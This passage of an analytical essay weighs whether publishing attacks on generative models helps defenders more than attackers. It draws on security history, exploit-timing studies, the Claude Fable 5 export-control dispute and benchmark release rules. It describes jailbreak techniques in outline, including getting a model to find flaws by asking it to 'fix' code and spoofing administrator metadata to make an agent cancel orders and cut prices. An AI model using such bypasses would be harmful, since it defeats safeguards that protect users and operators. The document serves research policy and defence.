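A researcher who publishes attack code gives it to attackers as well as to colleagues. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Several teams published similar models and justified this with arguments from computer security: attackers would build their own models anyway, defenders need to study attacks, and secrecy doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold for AI.

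### What the balance depends on

Attackers gain less from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from each other. Their gain also depends on whether they can use the knowledge, given their skills and how much work remains after reading the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that another research group would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

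The same two factors apply to defenders, but whether their knowledge leads to protection also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much money and effort it takes to spread.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that, of 100 would-be attackers, 5 could invent a prompt optimiser, 15 could build one from a paper, and 40 could run finished code. Publishing the paper would add 10 attackers, and publishing the code would add another 25. Publishing trained weights helps people who can't afford the training. AI coding assistants probably narrow the gap between publishing a paper and publishing its code, because they can write the code from the paper's description.

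Publication works well for software flaws because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. It works badly for locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are closer to the lock case. For example, when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix.

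They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They argue from examples, without measurements, and leave out the other benefits of open research.

### SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Security researchers have published attack tools for decades. One of the fiercest early disputes was over SATAN, a program by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema that scanned a network over the internet, listed its security flaws and explained how to fix them. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that an industry newspaper had compared SATAN's release to posting assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. The Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reports that Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics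 over the program, and that he argued it would force managers to fix flaws they already knew about.

Every flaw on SATAN's list was already public, but Brown noted that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. Expert attackers therefore gained little. SATAN mainly helped people who could run a Unix program but had never compiled such a list, both novice hackers and the managers of neglected networks. The managers also had fixes available and some warning. Under the release plan reproduced in *Summary*, a post for managers of Sun computers, selected expert sites received the program on 24 February 1995, and the documentation came out on 15 March, three weeks before the program's public release.

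On the day SATAN was publicly released, Farmer's former employer, Silicon Graphics, sent its customers a security advisory, *Release of SANTA/SATAN tool and SGI specifics* (1995), and urged them to act on it as soon as possible. Farmer had hoped for this effect. He later said, "Fortunately, the Internet survived" (Farrow, 2014, *Interview with Dan Farmer*), but its survival doesn't show how many break-ins SATAN caused or prevented.

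Metasploit, a free testing framework that dates from 2003, goes further than SATAN because it contains working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 971 catalogued flaws that Metasploit covers and 19,024 collections of exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub, so Metasploit holds a small part of what is public. It contributes packaging that lets a user test or attack a system without understanding the flaw.

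Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its makers restrict sales to security teams, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, including in ransomware attacks. In June 2024, a police operation coordinated by Europol identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the program and got 593 of them taken offline. Many of these criminals could probably have written something similar, but they used Cobalt Strike because it worked and saved them the effort. A tool's uplift (what an attacker can do with it beyond what was possible before) therefore includes time saved as well as new abilities.

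### Does published exploit code lead to more attacks?

Criminals clearly use testing tools, but they might have attacked just as often without them. The best data on whether the tools lead to more attacks comes from software flaws in the CVE catalogue, an international list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier and a publication date.

Attacks can rise steeply after disclosure. A study by Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But disclosure reveals that a flaw exists, along with its technical details and often a patch that attackers can study, so the rise can't be attributed to exploit code alone. All 18 flaws had also already proved useful to attackers.

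When exploit code appears, it tends to appear quickly. Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%, with a median delay of 2 days and a mean of 91. *GitHub Engagement Signals* reports that the median delay on GitHub fell from 6 days in 2023 and 2024 to 1 day in 2025. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because late exploits for recent flaws have had less time to appear.

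Fixes often come sooner still. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with a patch on GitHub and found that programmers had written the fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, a median of 18 days earlier. The sample leaves out flaws without such a patch, so it overstates how quickly defenders fix flaws. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) puts the median time to create a fix at 34 days.

A patch protects only the people who install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the race as a product:

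$$\text{exploitable share}(t) = \text{share of systems unpatched}(t) \times \text{share of exploits developed}(t)$$

In this model, if 60% of systems are unpatched when half of the exploits exist, 30% are exploitable. With values from earlier studies, the exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and then declines slowly. Faster exploit writing raises this share a lot, but faster patch writing lowers it only slightly, because most patches already exist when flaws are disclosed. The 41% presumably applies only to the small minority of flaws that someone eventually exploits.

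Defenders can use exploit code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a program that turns public exploits into rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. For 33 of the flaws it examined, a public exploit appeared a median of 22 days before the first detection rule. Defenders could have started writing rules when the exploits appeared, but attackers could also have used the exploits from then on.

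*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the most useful recent test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these organisations with 26 other large firms outside China. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by at least two thirds, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Yet attackers still exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and picking the most rewarding flaws.

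The figures below, also from Mosk, cover flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and followed until late October 2026.

| Whose products | Flaws with public exploit code | Flaws exploited | Share of exploited flaws already under attack when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 4.61% | 2.39% | 57% |
| 26 large firms outside China | 2.53% | 1.42% | 44% |
| Chinese firms | 2.25% | 1.61% | 25% |
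| All other firms | 4.75% | 1.49% | 41% |

The "other" firms had slightly more public exploit code per flaw than the Glasswing firms but much less exploitation. More than half of the exploited Glasswing flaws were under attack before disclosure, so code that researchers published afterwards cannot have started those attacks.

Still, Mosk did not test the release of exploit code directly. Anthropic chose the firms, which were few, and the counts are enough to rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. By a standard forecasting score, the later flaws were about as likely to be exploited as the earlier ones, which does not support the idea that AI finds less interesting flaws that attackers would ignore anyway.

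The underlying dates are also poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. Only 36% had a dated public exploit and only 16% a dated patch. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were really the dates when exploit code was published, because one data collector had confused the two. This error would have made those attacks appear to begin on the day the code came out.

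After excluding unreliable dates, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could determine whether exploitation or a patch came first for 366 flaws. For 59 of them, evidence of a patch came after evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. Even the remaining exploitation dates often show when a catalogue listed an attack, which may be long after the attack began.

None of these studies compares similar flaws with and without published code, as an experiment would. Publication probably makes some attacks happen sooner. The evidence that it increases the total number of attacks is much weaker, and it comes from a field where a fix usually exists.

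### Where the comparison with software fails

Most of the flaws covered in *PoCEvolve* already had a fix when the public learned of them. Failures of generative models rarely have such a fix. Retraining can lower an attack's success rate without removing the weakness, as the previous section showed, and papers on adversarial prompts are often published without a fix.

An optimiser also stays useful longer than an exploit. Once everyone has installed the patch for a flaw, the Metasploit module for that flaw is useless. TuRBO does not depend on any particular flaw, so attackers and testers can both run it again after every repair.

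Some adversarial prompts work on several companies' models, so warning only one vendor before publication could leave the others exposed. If a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the vulnerable version stays available even if the next one is fixed. A black-box tool may add little harm in that case, though, because someone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

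Generative models are easier to protect than ordinary software in one respect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. In the 2022 model of software flaws, slow installation keeps the exploitable share high.

Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of faked voices and fake news concern AI used against people. A prompt optimiser attacks the model itself, which someone can change, so it is more like a software exploit than their general conclusion implies. If the attack produces a convincing fake, however, it can still harm the people who are deceived, and they have no equivalent of a software patch.

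### What real attackers do

Evidence about real attacks on generative models comes mainly from company reports and a few court cases. There was already reason to expect attackers to use simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice seldom use the techniques that researchers study. For example, some phishing pages got past an image-based detector because their makers had blurred, cropped or removed a company's logo, which takes minutes and needs no optimiser.

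Later reports on generative models fit this. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group wrote that people had tried and failed to get round Gemini's safeguards with basic rewording and publicly available jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safeguards). In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, claiming to be doing defensive testing for a security company.

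The court case closest to this subject is Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials to reach the company's image-generation service, then resold access with instructions for making forbidden pictures, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

None of these accounts describes anyone running an optimiser like TuRBO or BRT. The attackers stole access, lied about their purpose or copied an attack that someone else had posted. The copying suggests that a finished prompt is more useful to most attackers than the program that found it.

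How much does this absence prove? Suppose attackers use an optimiser in a share $p$ of incidents, and investigators would recognise and report it with probability $d$. The chance of seeing no such report in $n$ independent incidents is

$$(1 - pd)^n$$

If investigators could detect every case and found none in 50 incidents, they could rule out a share above about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If they would notice only one case in five, the limit would rise to about 29%.

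Detection could easily be that poor, since providers can't see searches on downloaded models and may not recognise those that use readable prompts. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Records of software attacks have similar gaps, even though many organisations watch for them. Mosk found that the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after publication for Chinese products and on the same day for Glasswing firms' products, and that this difference was mostly due to who was looking.

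The reports therefore support the narrow conclusion that the attackers whom companies have caught and described could manage without an optimiser. That could change if developers block the easier methods, because attackers who can no longer copy a working prompt would have more reason to search for one.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

People who can all see what was done to a model may still disagree about whether it was an attack. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

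According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) explains that the model had refused to review the code for security problems but produced patches when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

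Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess the report, thought this was not a bypass. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and argues that removing this ability from the model would make it worse at defence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

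The government's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. James (2026) reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* that the presidential adviser David Sacks claimed the company had refused to fix the problem. Axios also mentions fears about Chinese access to Mythos, so the Amazon finding may not have been the only cause.

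Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, an attacker's gain depends on what they could have done without the model. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, the uplift from this technique was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Moussouris, who told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her, also described the work as routine. By her account, the code Fable 5 was tested on contained only known or deliberately planted flaws, so the test could not show how well it would find new ones in real software.

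The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter took less than three weeks and reached every user at once, which few software patches do. But it flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Moussouris was right that a fix would have a downside for defenders.

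The wording of a request to repair code is not enough to tell whether it comes from a maintainer or from someone looking for a way to break in. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had presented itself as a team of defensive testers. Governments that try to control the activity also have difficulty separating defence from attack. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. It took years of renegotiation to win exemptions for defensive work.

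## Does the claim that these tools mainly serve defence hold up?

Researchers who publish attacks on generative models often argue that defenders will gain more from them than attackers will. The two papers by Maus and colleagues and the paper on BRT each address the question briefly, but they differ in how much they claim.

### Three impact statements

In 2023, Maus and colleagues called any automated method of manipulating generative models a "double-edged sword". They accepted that people could use their method to get round a model's safeguards, but thought it could also make work on alignment more systematic than the hand-crafted efforts of the time. They concluded that the advantages "currently outweigh the potential drawbacks" because people could already write jailbreaks by hand with relative ease.

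A year later, in the JoCo paper, Maus and different co-authors wrote that the value of such methods for hardening models "strongly outweighs that risk". They no longer mentioned hand-made attacks or limited the claim to the present, and they gave no new argument for the stronger wording. Neither paper includes an experiment on hardening models.

Lee and colleagues make a weaker claim. They say that finding failures with fewer queries contributes to "cost-effective AI safety", because companies increasingly offer large models through a paid interface, customers build their own chatbots on top, and each query usually costs money. An attacker who pays for queries would save money too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use BRT to produce harmful content, but they don't say whether the harm would outweigh the benefit to safety.

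### What the claim depends on

None of these statements sets out a complete argument. A full version needs something like the five premises below.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little that they lack | People with the tool do no better than people without it | People with the tool break systems that resist hand-made attacks |
| Testers gain much | The tool finds many distinct failures that other tests miss | The tool mostly finds known failures again |
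| Findings lead to fixes | Developers change their systems after receiving reports | Developers don't act on reports, or nobody sends any |
| Fixes outlast the attack | New, adaptive attacks succeed less often after a fix | A small variation on the attack works again |
| Secrecy would not have held | Other people find the same method independently | Attackers go without the method for years |

The claim compares the benefit to defenders with the benefit to attackers, so it can hold even if one premise is weak. For example, if attackers gain almost nothing, a modest benefit to testers is enough. Findings can also be useful without a fix, such as when they persuade a company to delay a release.

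### Do attackers gain little?

The best test would give the tool to some attackers but not others and compare how well the two groups do against the same system. None of the three papers did this. The attackers whom companies have caught and described managed without an optimiser. For systems that are easy to break, this supports the premise that attackers don't need such tools.

Evidence on automation in general, however, suggests that it helps attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where people practise attacking protected chatbots. Its 30 challenges included getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. People who used scripts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Scripted sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones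 averaged 8. In one scripted session, the first success came on the 614th attempt.

Each challenge needs only one success, so this is closer to an attacker's task than a tester's. But the people who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined. Mulla and colleagues, whose company runs Crucible, partly used the number of requests to decide which sessions were automated, so some of the gap may reflect persistence. The site also gave everyone sample code for sending queries, so the results don't show how much a published optimiser would add to a script that users could write themselves.

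A model specialised for attacks seems to help most on hard targets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. This limits the argument from 2023. Hand-made attacks may have been easy then, but some later safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, withstood thousands of hours of them. Attackers could therefore gain more from a tool against systems that better resist manual attacks.

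### When does scale help testers more?

If attackers don't need these tools because they can write attacks by hand, testers don't need them either. For the tools to mainly serve defence, they must offer something that testers need more than attackers do, such as more failures or a wider range of them.

Lee and colleagues' results on provocative messages show how this could happen. With BRT's editing version, an attacker who wanted one offensive reply would need about 1.5 queries on average, instead of 4 when choosing messages at random. A tester with 20,000 queries would find about 13,300 failures instead of 5,000. The failures were also more varied in wording (a Self-BLEU score of 37.6 instead of 42.1), although differently worded messages can expose the same fault.

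A simple model shows when testers gain more. Suppose a system has $N$ separate faults, and each prompt has a probability $p$ of exposing any particular one and never exposes two at once. The average numbers of prompts needed are

$$\text{to find one fault: } \frac{1}{Np} \qquad\qquad \text{to find them all: } \frac{1}{p}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If a model has 100 faults and each prompt has a 0.1% chance of exposing any given one, an attacker needs 10 prompts on average to find one fault, while a tester needs about 5,190 to find them all. At one prompt a minute, that takes the attacker 10 minutes and the tester 86 hours. A tool that tripled the probability for each fault would save the attacker about 7 minutes and the tester about 58 hours.

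If only one fault remains, both formulas give $1/p$, so the tool saves the attacker and the tester the same amount of time. Testers therefore have the largest advantage when a system has many faults that are easy to find, and lose it as developers remove those faults.

The advantage also depends on the tool finding a variety of faults, so the argument fits BRT better than TuRBO or JoCo. Testers have to repeat their work after each update, while an attacker can often reuse one prompt. But an attacker whose prompts keep getting blocked needs a steady supply of new ones, and would also benefit from a tool that finds many.

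More attempts do not guarantee wider coverage. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that people were often the most effective attackers, especially against defences that change or depend on context. By July 2026, in scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded more often on average than human competitors' attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it could not test its attacks, and did better when it could.

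These findings are compatible because they measure different things. For human attackers, Nasr and colleagues counted a success if any competitor succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates. A large group may find unusual attacks even if most of its members do worse than a machine. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement. It also notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, which makes it hard to say how much testers gain.

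### Do findings lead to lasting fixes?

In the clearest cases of findings leading to fixes, companies attacked their own models, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Outside reports can also lead to fixes, as the one on Claude Fable 5 did, though Anthropic was under pressure from export controls at the time.

Academic papers give less evidence of fixes. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) states that technical reports were sent to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, but disclosure was still under way when the paper was submitted. *Moral Combat* (2026) justifies publishing a jailbreak on the grounds that openness motivates developers to build better safeguards. That may be true, but it doesn't show that developers acted.

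*ADVERSA* (2026) included successful attacks on commercial models, but the author did not notify the companies because the general techniques were already well known. This is a reasonable argument that publication would add little risk. However, the techniques still worked after earlier researchers had published them, which weakens the premise that findings lead to fixes.

Developers may also receive more reports than they can handle. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, by November 2026 developers had fixed 506 of the 2,118 flaws reported through one programme, Patch the Planet. Software companies were still meeting a standard 120-day deadline for reports sent through another programme, and three were fixing their own code at a much higher rate than before. But most flaws reported in bulk remained unfixed. Generative models may be easier to fix, since one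 round of retraining can cover thousands of prompts, whereas each software flaw usually needs its own patch.

Whether a fix lasts depends on how much the next attack differs from the last. While GPT-Red and its defenders trained together, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Later versions of the attacker were also nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking any given version of the defender. As with Gemini, there is much stronger evidence that training protects against known kinds of attack than against new ones.

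### Would secrecy have held?

The ideas behind these tools would have been hard to keep secret. TuRBO and Square Attack had been public since 2019. In 2023, two separate groups published ways to attack generative models with Bayesian optimisation, and Maus and colleagues cite a third that was using reinforcement learning at the same time to get past image filters. GPT-Red found a strategy, imitating a model's own reasoning, that was new to OpenAI, but other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

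Independent discovery reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. If someone else would have released BRT a few months later, the original paper gave attackers and testers only a few months' head start. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection also applies, because every research group could justify publishing by saying that another group would soon do the same.

*Claudini* supports both sides. Its AI agents devised new attack algorithms without human help during the search, which suggests that keeping one method secret would not delay others for long. But the agents started with a library of existing attacks and their results, so earlier publications had given them much of what they needed.

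Prompts and trained tools are easier to keep private than ideas. *ADVERSA* withholds its exact prompts because they could help attackers without adding much for researchers. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal tool, so OpenAI could use it for defence without giving it to others. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models, and few attackers would have enough to reproduce it from a published description. BRT, by contrast, runs on a single graphics card.

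### Who benefits from low query counts?

One weakness in the claim that a more efficient search favours defence is that the people best placed to fix a model have the least need to save queries.

| Who is searching | Access | What fewer queries reduce |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner | Weights, gradients and unlimited queries | Computing time |
| An outside tester working with the owner | Usually the public interface, sometimes more | Cost and delay |
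| An independent researcher or customer | The public interface | Cost, delay and the risk of a suspended account |
| An attacker on a closed model | The public interface | Cost, delay and the risk of detection |
| An attacker with downloaded weights | Weights, gradients and unlimited queries | Computing time |

Low query counts therefore help outsiders most, whether they are testing a model or attacking it. Attackers and some independent researchers also benefit from avoiding detection, but model owners and the testers they work with don't need to.

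One reply is that outside testers are an important part of defence. A company may overlook its own model's failures or have reasons to play them down, and customers who build products on the model can't look inside it. Lee and colleagues wrote with such customers in mind, who might not test at all without a search that needs fewer queries.

Another reply is that generation is slow even for owners, although Maus and colleagues' runs were much quicker than their warning implied. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence that even an owner with enormous computing power can benefit from using queries efficiently. With the same number of queries, an attacker that learned from each result succeeded more often than one that made separate attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. OpenAI cared most about large numbers of queries because it wanted the attacks for training.

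A black-box test can also cover the whole deployed system, including filters and other software around the model. For one test, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel someone else's order. It did this by adding false metadata that made its message appear to come from an administrator. A test of the model's weights alone could easily have missed a weakness in how the wider system handled messages.

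This last reply is a good argument for black-box testing, but not for low query counts, because OpenAI could practise in a simulation as much as it liked. An attacker who built a similar simulation could also practise there and then send only a few queries to the real system, which would be harder for the provider to notice.

### How authors justify attacks in practice

Researchers were claiming that attacks serve defence before they turned to generative models. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 91 papers on attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that had begun requiring statements on the wider effects of research. Of the 88 papers with a statement:

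- 58 mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work.
- 45 mentioned a negative effect, including 23 that mentioned a security risk.
- 62 treated robustness as good in itself, and 11 did not.
- 38 assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, while 8 rejected that view.
- 5 discussed the ethics of doing the research.

By this standard, Maus et al. and Lee et al. did better than most, because all three of their statements mention misuse. People may also write such statements to satisfy a requirement, so the counts are an imperfect guide to what they believe.

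The study also challenges an assumption behind all five premises, that making a model harder to attack is good for the public. People can use attacks to avoid facial recognition, or to find out whether a company trained a model on their data without consent. In those cases, a more robust model protects its owner but leaves the people it affects worse off.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a later audit from a related field, reviewed 54 papers on language-model agents that break into computer systems on their own. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged their work was dual use, only 7 reported a specific countermeasure, such as restricting access to the tool, reporting vulnerabilities or giving defenders advice about language-model attackers. One of the other 23 papers also did so. If general security advice counts as a countermeasure, the figure for the 31 papers rises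 from 7 to 16.

By contrast, 49 papers described precautions to stop the agent from causing damage during the experiments. Those precautions don't protect against someone who later downloads the agent, and 27 papers released their code or attack prompts. Nine described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the provider. Only four explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead.

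Happe and Cito examined what authors wrote, so they would have missed any private reports to companies. The agents they studied can also attack computer networks directly, which makes them more immediately dangerous than a program that finds odd prompts for an image generator. The proportions may therefore differ for papers on generative models.

Some recent authors do compare the two sides. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that give a model a persona, names a particular jailbreak and its creator. The authors reasoned that jailbreaks already circulate freely among the people who make them but that few others have studied them, so publishing was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attacks. They considered the gains to both attackers and testers, but relied on judgement and measured neither.

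### The case against routine jailbreak papers

A new attack that gives attackers little may also give defenders little. Rando argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that this is true of most jailbreak research. Rando compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for higher scores at classifying pictures, and argues that researchers are now chasing slightly higher success rates against models already known to be vulnerable.

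In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando argues that researchers usually benefit only from attacks that reveal a new vulnerability, not from better ways to exploit an old one. One piece of evidence is that the field still tests robustness with the original GCG attack instead of its slightly improved successors. Rando also draws on the history of buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory. After a famous article explained how to exploit them, the important research introduced fundamentally different attacks or new defences, not hundreds of variations.

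Rando recommends attacking systems that developers claim are robust, or studying new settings such as agents. Showing that a slightly changed attack gets past a patch adds little, because researchers already know that such patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

The version on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, includes replies from colleagues. Some said researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but thinks researchers should still ask themselves the question. Others said that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Rando answers the objection that systems are becoming more robust with much the same point as in *Position*, that the worst case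 remains unsolved.

*Claudini* suggests a stronger objection. Its new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time against one open safety filter, while existing ones reached at most 50%. A developer who tested the filter only with the older attacks would have thought it much safer than it was. A better attack on a known weakness can therefore matter if it changes a decision about whether a defence is good enough.

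JoCo's attack experiments do poorly by Rando's standard because they partly repeated earlier successes, though the method also has uses other than attacks. The dog and aircraft tasks didn't test a safeguard, because Stable Diffusion's developers had not tried to stop it from drawing either. That made the experiments safe to publish, but they provide little evidence of how much attackers or testers would gain against a system built to resist attacks.

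## What should researchers release, and to whom?

A paper on a prompt optimiser has at least five parts that researchers can release or withhold separately. Maus and colleagues could safely print the prompts that made an image model draw a dog instead of a mountain, because an unwanted picture of a dog harms nobody. If the same program had found prompts that bypassed a safety filter, they could still have published the equations and withheld the prompts.

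| Part | What other researchers gain | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that a search can find adversarial prompts from outputs alone | A reason to study the threat | Little, unless the idea is new |
| The algorithm, with its equations and settings | A design they can rebuild and criticise | The same design, which still takes skill and time to build |
| Runnable code | A way to repeat the experiment and test new defences | A tool that works on new targets |
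| Working prompts | Direct evidence for the claimed successes | A result that takes no skill, until someone blocks it |
| Success rates for named products | A basis for comparing products and pressing developers to act | A guide to the easiest target |

The biggest difference between attack code and working prompts is that the code stays useful longer. A copied prompt stops working once the developer blocks it, but someone with the code can search for a replacement, as Google DeepMind did when it ran new searches against Gemini.

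Code also has great scientific value, because readers can use it to find a paper's mistakes and fill in its omissions. For example, a reader with JoCo's code could check whether its trust region ever shrank.

### The MLCommons rules

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published unusually detailed release rules in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests eight open-weight language models on 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

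Maple and colleagues reject complete openness as the default. Before releasing details of a weakness, they consider its possible consequences and four properties:

- **Severity:** how much harm could follow.
- **Transferability:** whether the attack works on other models.
- **Scalability:** whether attackers can repeat it cheaply in large numbers.
- **Patchability:** whether the developer can fix it.

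They give no formula for combining these. A prompt optimiser does badly on the last three because it works on many models, runs automatically and keeps working after any single patch, so the case for releasing one depends on how severe the likely misuse is and how much attackers could already do. But if a prompt works on only one company's hosted model, the company can often block it, and the researcher can then publish it.

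MLCommons treated every release as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result, and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. For each type of hazard, it also asked whether the content has any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources. Publishing instructions matters more when they lack information.

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Withheld |
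|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification of attack mechanisms | The specific attacks used, the rewritten requests and the code |
| Automated judge | The scoring rules, the stages of judging and the measured error rates | The models that make up the judge, their prompts and the decision thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack, plus results by hazard and by attack category for all models together | Each model's results by hazard or attack category |

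Imprecision is another reason, besides danger, for withholding the detailed results. A member organisation proposed that MLCommons should publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and the first version, with 24 requests per hazard, can't provide adequate ones. If a model gave unsafe answers to five of the 24 plain requests, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 9% to 40%, before any allowance for the judge's mistakes. The judge tends to mark safe answers as unsafe, and its error rate is still above MLCommons' target.

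With better measurements, MLCommons expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation in future. Child-safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. Even then, MLCommons expects to keep results on indiscriminate weapons pooled across models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialised knowledge.

Maple and colleagues also want to stop developers from training their models on the test. If the requests are public, a developer can teach a model to refuse those and little else, and if the judge is public, a developer can tune answers to satisfy it. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires anyone who submits an attack to release the resulting prompts. MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark is a compromise, with a public practice set and a private official one.

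Readers of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark have to take much of the evidence on trust, because only authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records. MLCommons says that verification should not rely on developers vouching for themselves. So far, a member organisation has used this access to review the attack code. That is better than no review, but a review by an auditor with no connection to MLCommons would provide stronger evidence.

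### Three other choices from 2026

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) released the full code of an attack that hides malicious Android apps from machine-learning detectors. The licence forbids harmful uses. Their best argument for openness is that, of the ten earlier attacks they reviewed, only five had public attack code and none had public code for testing whether the altered app still worked.

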